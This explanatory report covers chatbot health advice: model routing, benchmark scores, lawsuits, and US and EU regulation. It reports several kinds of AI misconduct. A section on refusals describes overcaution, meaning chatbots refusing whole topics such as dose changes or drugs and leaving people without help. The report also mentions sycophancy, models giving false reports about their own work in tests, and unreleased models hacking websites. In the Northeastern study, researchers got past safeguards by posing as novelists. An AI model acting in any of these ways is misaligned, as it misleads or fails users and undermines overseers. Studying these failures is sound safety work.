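Later that month, users noticed that their chats with GPT-4o had changed, and many objected. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages within a chat. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The switch can itself do some harm, because someone who has just written about something painful may feel rebuffed by an unexplained change of tone.

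Switching models one message at a time can also send a risky follow-up question to the ordinary model. A user might mention making herself sick after meals, get a careful answer from the safer model, and then ask how many calories are in a bagel. If the classifier evaluates that question by itself, the ordinary model answers it. The ordinary model still has the earlier messages, but it may not give them enough weight. Keeping the safer model for the rest of the chat would prevent this but cost more.

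OpenAI has not published a separate measurement of routing's effect. Its estimate that undesired answers about self-harm fell by 65% covers the improved model and the other safeguards together. The company could isolate routing's effect without putting users at risk by running simulations with and without routing and having clinicians grade the answers.

### Health tests before release

Developers can also test a model before releasing it. OpenAI's main health test, HealthBench, contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations built with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder. The doctors' criteria give credit for steps such as asking about a missing symptom, and another language model grades the answers. HealthBench Hard uses difficult cases, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians.

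The scores below, out of 100, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August for ChatGPT's everyday models, and from the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | 55.0 | 31.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

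Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than it looks. Sol has a higher score on the professional test in the Astra card, 60.5, probably because OpenAI tested a different version or setting. Astra beat that score by 4.2 points. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on 22 September because it had set up the original tests wrongly.

Long answers satisfy more criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. On the professional test it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

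68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

A model that scores well on average can still give a dangerous answer. TechRound reports that when OpenAI asked its 2025 models each question 16 times, the worst answer could score a third below the average. Users normally ask once and can't tell whether they got the worst answer.

OpenAI also compared ChatGPT with doctors, who wrote replies to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher on every criterion (OpenAI). The model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. This is strong evidence about the quality of the written replies, but the doctors couldn't examine anyone or hold a real consultation, and no patients took part. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models' medical knowledge did little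 to help members of the public who described their symptoms incompletely.

None of these scores isolates eating disorders. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, notes that such conditions often lack a dedicated benchmark. OpenAI's August card has no eating disorder category in its general safety tests but introduced one for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable answer in 81% of these cases, the lowest score of the six areas tested, compared with 99% for self-harm. Because OpenAI chose hard cases for both, the figures don't show how often teenagers get bad answers.

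The June version of the previous model scored 64% on the same eating disorder cases, 17 points lower than the newer model, but OpenAI says it found no statistically significant differences between the models. A gap that large would normally be significant unless the test had fewer than about 50 cases, so either the test was very small or OpenAI's statement does not apply to this category. OpenAI reports a further gain for Astra, with eating disorders among the two areas that improved most for under-18s.

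Testing protects users only if a bad result can delay a release. In August, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in simulated long conversations about self-harm were acceptable, down from 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. These trials were better evidence than the user trial OpenAI had relied on before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because they counted bad answers instead of users' approval. But conversations about self-harm are so rare that a trial would have to be very large to detect a modest increase in bad answers.

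After that GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. The August card has no separate score for sycophancy. Its nearest measure, emotional reliance, covers a user's attachment to ChatGPT and would not detect a reply that wrongly sides with the user against a husband. The Astra card's deception tests mostly concern false reports about the model's own work. OpenAI may test for sycophancy without publishing the results, but then outsiders can't tell whether the problem is getting better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, adds a test called MentalHealthBench.

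### Withdrawing a model

Developers can withdraw a faulty model before finding the cause of the fault. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version. Developers can do this only if they have kept a working older version, and restoring it also brings back any faults the update had fixed.

Withdrawing a model causes more disruption the longer people have used it. Companies that built products on it have to test a replacement, and some users lose what they regard as a companion. The complaints about routing, which changed only some messages, suggest how strongly people can react. Developers also can't withdraw open-weight models, because people have copies on their own computers.

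A newer model isn't necessarily safer on every subject. Researchers at Northeastern University tested old and recent models and found that the two worst, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were older ones now largely out of use. But the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek still failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions.

### Suicide first, other conditions later

The Northeastern study is the clearest evidence that protection is uneven. Northeastern Global News reports that Annika Schoene, Cansu Canca and their colleagues held hundreds of conversations with eight chatbots about 16 conditions. They sometimes stated a harmful intention openly and sometimes disguised it, for example by posing as a novelist. Most models' safeguards on suicide and self-harm held up against repeated attempts to get around them, although the same researchers had earlier found few protections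 in that area. The safeguards soon failed on eating disorders, drugs, bipolar disorder and most other conditions. Some models responded more cautiously about insomnia than about eating disorders, which are far more dangerous.

Claude refused most often, and Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model. The other three had an 81% failure rate, which should be read with some caution because the researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards. Some failures are also debatable. One chatbot explained how a character in a novel might hide postnatal depression from her doctor, which a real novelist could reasonably want to know. But if chatbots always answer people who say they are writing fiction, a woman hiding her own depression can get the same advice by saying so.

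*Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared how successive OpenAI models responded to risky requests. It added context that made the models more forthcoming and counted how often a reply invited the user to continue.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 90% | 23% |
| Eating disorders | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| Substance abuse | 92% | 91% | 69% |

An invitation to continue isn't always harmful, since the chatbot might be offering to help find a therapist. Still, of the three topics tested (suicide, self-harm and eating disorders), the rate of these invitations fell most for suicide, by 67 percentage points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It fell by 29 and 22 points for the other two. Every model did almost perfectly on all three topics in a simpler test of openly dangerous requests, so the gap between topics appears when requests are less direct.

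These changes fit the view that companies fix the problems that get them into the news. The Raine family's lawsuit in August 2025 was about suicide, and OpenAI's October update covered suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents about eating disorders, and first published its scores on that topic for teenagers, in August 2026. Google removed its summaries for the liver test searches that a newspaper had questioned, and newer chatbots no longer repeat the famous bromide mistake.

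Besides publicity, medical urgency may explain why companies started with suicide, since a suicidal user may die that night. Suicide is also easier to test for, because a direct request for a method is dangerous whoever makes it, whereas a request for a diet plan usually isn't. Outside researchers also chose to focus on suicide in *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots that deliberately covers only suicidal thoughts. These reasons explain why suicide came first better than they explain why the gap remained a year later. Schoene asked why companies had not done the same for drugs and eating disorders, since they evidently knew how. None of the companies replied to Northeastern's reporters before publication.

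When companies do respond to outside tests, they often say that the product has since changed. Meta said this about a Common Sense Media test and added that it trains its chatbots not to discuss eating disorders with teenagers in ways unsuitable for their age, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. Such replies may well be true, but outsiders can confirm them only by repeating the test. This would be easier if companies published scores for the same set of questions with every release. OpenAI has begun to do so for teenagers, but there is still no such published score for adults with eating disorders.

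### People with no other source of advice

Extending the suicide safeguards to every condition would be a mistake if it meant refusing more questions. Some people ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor, can't get an appointment or are ashamed to ask anyone else. Refusing to answer protects them from bad advice but doesn't help with the problem they asked about.

The harm from refusing whole topics is clearest with medicines and drugs. A woman who has already halved her epilepsy medicine needs to know that she should not drive and should ring her doctor or a pharmacist the same day. A student who has taken a sedative with alcohol needs to know that slow breathing is an emergency. A chatbot that refuses to discuss dose changes or illegal drugs would withhold this information, though it could provide it without writing a schedule for stopping the medicine or recommending a combination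 of drugs.

Emily Haroz, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention, told Scienceline that the technology needs safeguards but should not be banned from mental health care. *Private Yet Social* (2024), a study of chatbot use in eating disorder recovery, argues that safeguards should fit the particular condition.

Developers know much less about the harm caused by refusals than about the harm caused by bad answers. OpenAI counts needless refusals in its tests, but a count does not show whether users then find a doctor, try another chatbot or give up. A company could ask a sample of refused users a week later what they did next. It could also test models on pairs of similar requests, one dangerous and one that deserves help, so that a model that refused both would fail half the test. One pair might be a request for a 500-calorie-a-day meal plan and a question from someone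 who has eaten that little for a week and feels faint.

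## Who is liable in court

Some people harmed by chatbots before safeguards improved have sued. An American plaintiff usually has to show that the company sold a defective product or was careless, and that this was a substantial factor in causing an injury. The plaintiff has to prove that each point is more likely true than not. No court appears to have decided after a trial whether a company is liable for a chatbot's advice under this standard, so the best guides are a few early rulings and some older cases about books and social media.

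### Whether a chatbot is a product

Many of the lawsuits follow the pattern of *Raine v. OpenAI*, the complaint that Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025. It alleges, under both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Under strict liability, a company pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

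The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts also let a plaintiff show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Evidence of a safer design helps the plaintiff under this second test. Scott Winters, the pastor who had a pulmonary embolism, alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* that OpenAI could end conversations automatically and did so for copyright requests. If so, an automatic stop was possible, although a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognise than a blood clot that the user describes as a tender groin.

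These arguments work only if ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's court filings call it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and strict liability generally doesn't cover services. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California held that the ideas in a book are not a product either, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. The court added that aviation charts are products, because pilots use them as technical tools, and that software that fails to do its job might be one too.

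ChatGPT resembles both the mushroom encyclopedia and the charts. A wrong sentence about a supplement is like an error in the encyclopedia, while a memory feature that carries a false diagnosis into every new chat is like a fault in software. OpenAI is also closer to an author than to a publisher, because its own model writes the answers.

### The Garcia ruling

The first important decision on chatbots came on 21 May 2025 in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over the death of her son. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under her reasoning, a plaintiff has a better case about age checks, memory or training that rewards agreement than about one bad answer.

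Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the characters' output was speech. Psychiatric Times (2026) overstates the decision by describing it as a ruling that the output was not speech, because Conway left that question open for later in the case.

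The judge dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including those against Google and the two founders of Character.AI. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law considered the ruling on the founders especially important because it could affect other executives who were personally involved in a product. Winters and the Raines have also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

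The parties announced their settlement in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court had considered these issues. Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

### Negligence and warnings

Plaintiffs may be able to sue over a chatbot's advice even if the chatbot is not legally a product. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge overseeing a large group of lawsuits against social media companies ruled that their platforms were not products. She still let young users sue for negligence, and found that neither the First Amendment nor federal immunity barred that claim. In the first of those cases to reach trial, a jury awarded the plaintiff $6 million in March 2026. A chatbot company should find it harder to avoid a similar claim, because its own model writes the text, while social media companies mostly display other people's posts.

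To win on negligence, a user has to show what a reasonable company would have done differently, and OpenAI's own documents will help. They show, for example, that it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. But OpenAI made its admission about long conversations only in August 2025, after Raine and Sam Nelson had died and Winters had fallen ill, so Winters needs earlier evidence of what the company knew. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he cites a GPT-4o safety document that acknowledged a risk of emotional over-reliance. This helps him but is not conclusive, because relying on a chatbot for company is a different danger from relying on it for a diagnosis.

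Negligence is harder to prove when the injured person is not the user. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff in Doe v. OpenAI has a stronger case because she says she reported her former boyfriend to the company months before his arrest.

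A failure-to-warn claim requires a danger that the company knew or could have known about, and a warning that would have changed what the user did. According to the Winters complaint, the only label read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." It did not mention that the advice might become less cautious as a conversation went on. But OpenAI can point out that Winters's wife, a nurse, and people at his church urged him to get medical help and he still stayed at home, so a sentence at the bottom of the screen probably would not have persuaded him either. His best reply is that he discounted their advice because ChatGPT had reassured him, which is an argument about the product's design rather than its warnings.

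### Unfair competition and medicine without a licence

California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The Raines have a claim under it, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property and can generally recover only what they lost, not damages for an injury. The law is more useful for getting a court order that makes a company change its product.

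Winters also claims that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence, which California has long prohibited. Under a rule of evidence, the court presumes that a company was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to a person the law was meant to protect. If that presumption applied, OpenAI would have to prove that it had taken due care.

The claim has some force because ChatGPT allegedly told Winters that he had dysautonomia and gave him a personal recovery plan, whereas a medical book gives every reader the same text. But legislators wrote the prohibition for people who treat patients, and a court might not extend it to software. Winters also lives in Florida, so OpenAI can argue that nobody practised medicine on him in California.

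He also relies on a newer California law, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits AI developers and deployers from using terms that imply a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. This part of his case looks weak because the law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after his embolism. The law could apply to messages Bowen Wan received between New Year and her death in February 2026, but her family would have to find messages that implied a licensed person was advising her, and dangerous instructions for reducing a medicine don't necessarily do that.

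The case for unlicensed practice is strongest when a chatbot claims to be a doctor. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals, one of them with an invented licence number, ArentFox Schiff reports. The insurer Nippon Life made a similar claim outside medicine in March 2026, when it sued OpenAI, alleging that it had practised law without a licence, according to AI Law Wiki's *Cases*.

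### Free speech and Section 230

Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires intention and that only people have a right to it, citing for the second point a case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged passers-by to hear him talk. This argument isn't decisive, because a book has no intentions either, yet the First Amendment protects its publisher and readers. OpenAI could claim the same protection for itself and its users. A better reply is that free speech has never excused all harm done with words. A doctor who gives a patient negligent advice can't escape a malpractice claim by arguing that the treatment was only talk. In the Florida State case, the widow of a man killed in the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI (*Law360's Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

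Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for content that somebody else provided. Anyone who helps create the content, even in part, loses that protection. ChatGPT composes its answers, so the defence looks weak for it, but National Law Review still treated the question as open in May 2026. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss in Garcia, although the ruling is sometimes summarised as rejecting that defence.

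Google has a better argument for its AI Overviews, particularly when a summary repeats a web page almost word for word, as with the joke about eating rocks. The argument fails if the model added the harmful part. Character.AI is in between, because users write the character descriptions but the company's model writes the characters' dialogue.

### Terms of use and the user's own choice

OpenAI's terms have already helped it in one case, a defamation suit. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI pointed out that its terms include a warning about invented facts, and that the journalist knew the answer was false. A Georgia judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, 2024), but the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of the warnings and because the journalist had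 not believed the answer.

Injured users are in a different position because they did believe what they read. A company also can't normally use its terms to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer, but OpenAI can use them to argue that the user misused the product. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that in the Raine case the company blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT for his actions. This argument would be more persuasive if the misuse had been hard to foresee, but OpenAI built safeguards for suicidal users because it expected to have some.

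A user's own choices usually reduce the damages without ending the case. If a California jury set the losses at $1 million and found the user 40% responsible, the company would pay $600,000. David Rosenthal, who says ChatGPT reassured him when he ignored his doctor, might have his damages reduced this way. A company avoids paying only if the jury finds that it did nothing wrong or that something else entirely caused the harm.

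### Other illnesses and other drugs

Causation is probably the most difficult issue in the medical cases. The chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause, so an existing illness doesn't defeat a claim. But the plaintiff has to prove that the outcome would probably have been different without the advice, which can't be established from a chat log.

Nelson's parents have to persuade a jury that he would not have combined Xanax and kratom without ChatGPT's recommendation. He had also been drinking, so OpenAI may argue that the alcohol would have made the Xanax fatal anyway. Wan's parents need a neurologist to testify that reducing her medicine probably led to her death, because people who take the full dose can die the same way. Winters's doctors suspected that he already had small clots in June. If they were right, he should argue that ChatGPT delayed a diagnosis, not that it caused the clots.

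In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI said that a full reading of Raine's chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It cited suicidal thoughts he reported having had years before he used the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That number could hurt the company as much as help it, because it shows that the safeguard often worked but also that the product repeatedly detected the danger and let the conversations continue.

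### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

In February 2026 a San Francisco court began coordinating 12 cases under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. They came from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. One judge can now decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each plaintiff must still prove what caused their injury. The Winters case has since been added.

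*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They don't have to prove one user's injury as a family does. Four came from private plaintiffs whose lawyers expect to join the coordinated cases.

The few rulings so far have been about procedure. A federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit over a murder-suicide while a similar state case continued (*Courthouse News' OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*), so state and federal judges could reach different conclusions about the same product. In Doe's case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep her former boyfriend's account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg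 Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The logs could show whether ChatGPT led him on or mostly followed his instructions. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the company's liability as undecided.

### An airline that answered for its chatbot

Air Canada has already lost a case over wrong advice from a chatbot it deployed on its website, although the advice cost the customer only money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

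Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was reliable and another was not. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

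The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove because he had a screenshot, a written policy that contradicted it and a receipt. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would apply to any company that puts a chatbot on its own website, including a supermarket.

### The supermarket recipe bot

If a PAK'nSAVE customer in New Zealand had mixed the bot's "aromatic water mix" and injured her lungs, she would have had little scope to sue. A state scheme pays for treatment and part of lost earnings after an accident, including inhaling a harmful gas. In return, injured people give up the right to sue for compensation. They can still seek punitive damages, but courts reserve those for outrageous conduct.

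Under American rules, she could have sued both the supermarket and OpenAI.

| What she must show | Against the supermarket | Against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to take care | It invited the public to cook from its recipes | It never dealt with her, though the maker of a component can owe a duty to the final user |
| A defect or carelessness | Its rules against non-food items missed bleach and ammonia, and a list of permitted foods would have stopped both | Its model wrote the recipe, although ChatGPT already declined direct requests for poisonous gases |
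| A link to the injury | She made the drink because the page recommended it | The model was at fault, not just the way the supermarket used it |

The customer would have an easier case against the supermarket, because it had foreseen entries like hers. OpenAI could argue that it supplied a general model and that the supermarket chose the template and the checks. A component maker is usually liable only if the component itself was defective or the maker played a substantial part in designing the finished product. The customer would therefore need the contract, the system prompt and the exact model version, and would probably have to sue to get them.

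Her biggest problem in either case would be that she typed "bleach" herself, and a jury might well conclude that she knew better. A child who used the bot would have a stronger claim, despite the rule that users must be at least 18. So would a customer who entered only food and got instructions that left the chicken undercooked.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not the user pays for it. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Under the directive, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

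The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of use. They can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

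A supermarket that puts its own name on a recipe bot would count as the manufacturer, and the developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component. The customer could claim the full amount from either. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not divorce or a purely financial loss such as Moffatt's.

The directive may still not cover bad advice, because its introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court similarly held in 2021, under the old directive, that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. A developer will compare its chatbot's answers to that column, while an injured user will argue that the software malfunctioned.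 The user's argument is easier to make about a meal planner that adds up calories wrongly than about a chatbot that repeats a common myth.

The new rules cover only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December, and developers and users are likely to disagree about when an updated chatbot counts as a new product. Member states must also write the directive into national law by the same date. If a country is late, an injured user there can't sue a private company under the directive itself. The user would have to sue under the older national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

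## What regulators and legislatures have done

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, and legislatures can set rules for a product before it goes on sale, whereas a lawsuit usually follows an injury. Public bodies in the United States have used consumer protection law against chatbot companies and passed several laws on companion chatbots, while medical regulators have mostly left general chatbots alone. Nearly all of these measures concern children, suicide and emotional attachment, and they give little protection to an adult who asks for a diet plan.

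### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Both tests apply regardless of the technology involved, so they could cover a company that advertised a meal planner as safe for people with diabetes without having tested it.

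In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits. The answers might show whether any of the companies checks if its chatbot gives teenagers dieting advice. But the orders are part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and the FTC often takes years to publish the results of such studies, according to DLA Piper (2025).

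A second inquiry is closer to enforcement. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, which help it gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. It requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency had begun the investigation that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had also received such demands, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

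The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so harmful advice is not their main subject. The marketing documents could still matter for advice, because the FTC would have an ordinary deception case if a company told the public that its chatbot handled health questions safely while its own tests showed otherwise.

### State attorneys general

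Attorneys general first responded with letters, which have no legal force. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children. That December, dozens wrote to 13 companies about sycophantic and delusional answers and asked for safety tests before release. Sycophancy also makes chatbots side with one partner in a quarrel.

Florida went further and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is unusual because it covers everyday advice. It describes adverts in which ChatGPT creates recipes and self-care plans, and social media posts that promote it for managing health care. It alleges that these did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. The state contrasts this marketing with Sam Nelson's fatal overdose, the experiment by Bean and colleagues in which participants diagnosed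 themselves no better with a chatbot than without one, and the restrictive diets that ChatGPT gave to testers posing as teenagers.

An advert about recipes is not obviously false if ChatGPT usually writes good ones, and OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT carries a notice about mistakes. Florida's claim looks stronger for health care, where errors can do more harm and the state can cite studies. The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the case as undecided.

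Iowa, Arizona and at least six other states sued OpenAI in mid-October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and wanted industry-wide policies.

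These suits could change products without a verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. But that settlement binds only Meta, and a similar one with OpenAI would not bind a small company with a meal-planning app.

### Wellness products and medical devices

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely by the maker's claims, as Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* explains. Suppose two apps run on the same model and write the same low-sugar menu, but one is marketed as "balanced meals for busy families" and the other as "meals that treat your diabetes". Only the second is likely to be a device, and its maker may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe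 and works.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. It also excluded some tools for clinicians, if the clinician can independently review and understand the recommendation (Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*). The exclusion for clinicians' tools would not cover ChatGPT's advice to Scott Winters, the pastor with the pulmonary embolism, because he was a patient. OpenAI instead relies on its statement that it does not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment.

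The FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products and clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). Low-risk wellness tools such as fitness apps remain outside device regulation if their makers don't claim to diagnose or treat a condition (Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*). Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the changes add some flexibility without rewriting the earlier policy, though some commentators saw them as deregulation.

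The FDA has long treated help with weight-loss goals as wellness and treatment of anorexia as medical care. A company can therefore keep its diet app outside medical device rules by never mentioning eating disorders, even though people with those disorders are among the users the app could hurt most.

Marketing could bring a chatbot under FDA rules. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable tracker, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. ChatGPT interpreted the blood pressure readings that Winters typed in, but OpenAI had not sold it for that purpose. If OpenAI does promote ChatGPT for managing health care, as Florida alleges, the FDA could use the posts Florida cites as evidence of intended use.

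Medical device rules would fit a general chatbot badly. A maker normally has to show that a device works for a stated purpose, but people use ChatGPT for thousands of purposes, and OpenAI replaces the model every few months.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York passed the first of the new state laws. The law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. California, Oregon and Washington followed with similar laws, which Gluck (2026) compares in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

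| State | In force | Main duties | Names eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Crisis referrals; reminders every three hours that the user is talking to AI | No |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Crisis referrals; an AI notice if users could be misled; reminders for known minors to take a break | No |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Crisis referrals, with further help if the user remains at risk; break reminders for likely minors | No |
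| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Crisis referrals; AI notices for everyone; limits on manipulating minors | Yes |

In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The other three states also let individuals sue. Washington allows these suits under its general consumer protection act, which covers lost money or property but generally not physical injury.

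Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion depends on the state. California's and Washington's definitions include systems that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. Gluck thinks these definitions may cover general assistants. Oregon's definition is narrower because the product must also remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. ChatGPT has a memory and often ends its answers with a question, but a company could argue that these questions are neither unprompted nor emotional.

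Washington has the most detailed rules for minors. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from imitating a romantic partner, making a child feel guilty for leaving, encouraging secrets from parents or producing "outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends". These provisions match much of what families have alleged against Character.AI. But the word "designed" gives companies a defence, because the reply that compared a limit on screen time to years of abuse was probably not designed by anyone.

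Washington also requires operators to detect "self-harm, including eating disorders". Gluck warns that operators may struggle to tell harmful messages from harmless talk about health. The law is also unclear about what the chatbot may say after such a message is detected. Suppose Sharon Maxwell asked Tessa in 2027, from Seattle, how to lose weight without triggering her eating disorder, and Tessa counted as a companion chatbot. The operator would have to refer her to a crisis service and try to prevent answers that encourage or describe self-harm. But the law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, and a moderate calorie deficit does not clearly meet that definition, so the operator might comply even if Tessa gave the same bad advice with a hotline number added.

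Washington's original proposal would have done slightly more for adults with medical questions. According to Government Technology, it would have required a notice that the chatbot is not a health care provider whenever someone asked for mental or physical health advice. The final law has no such requirement.

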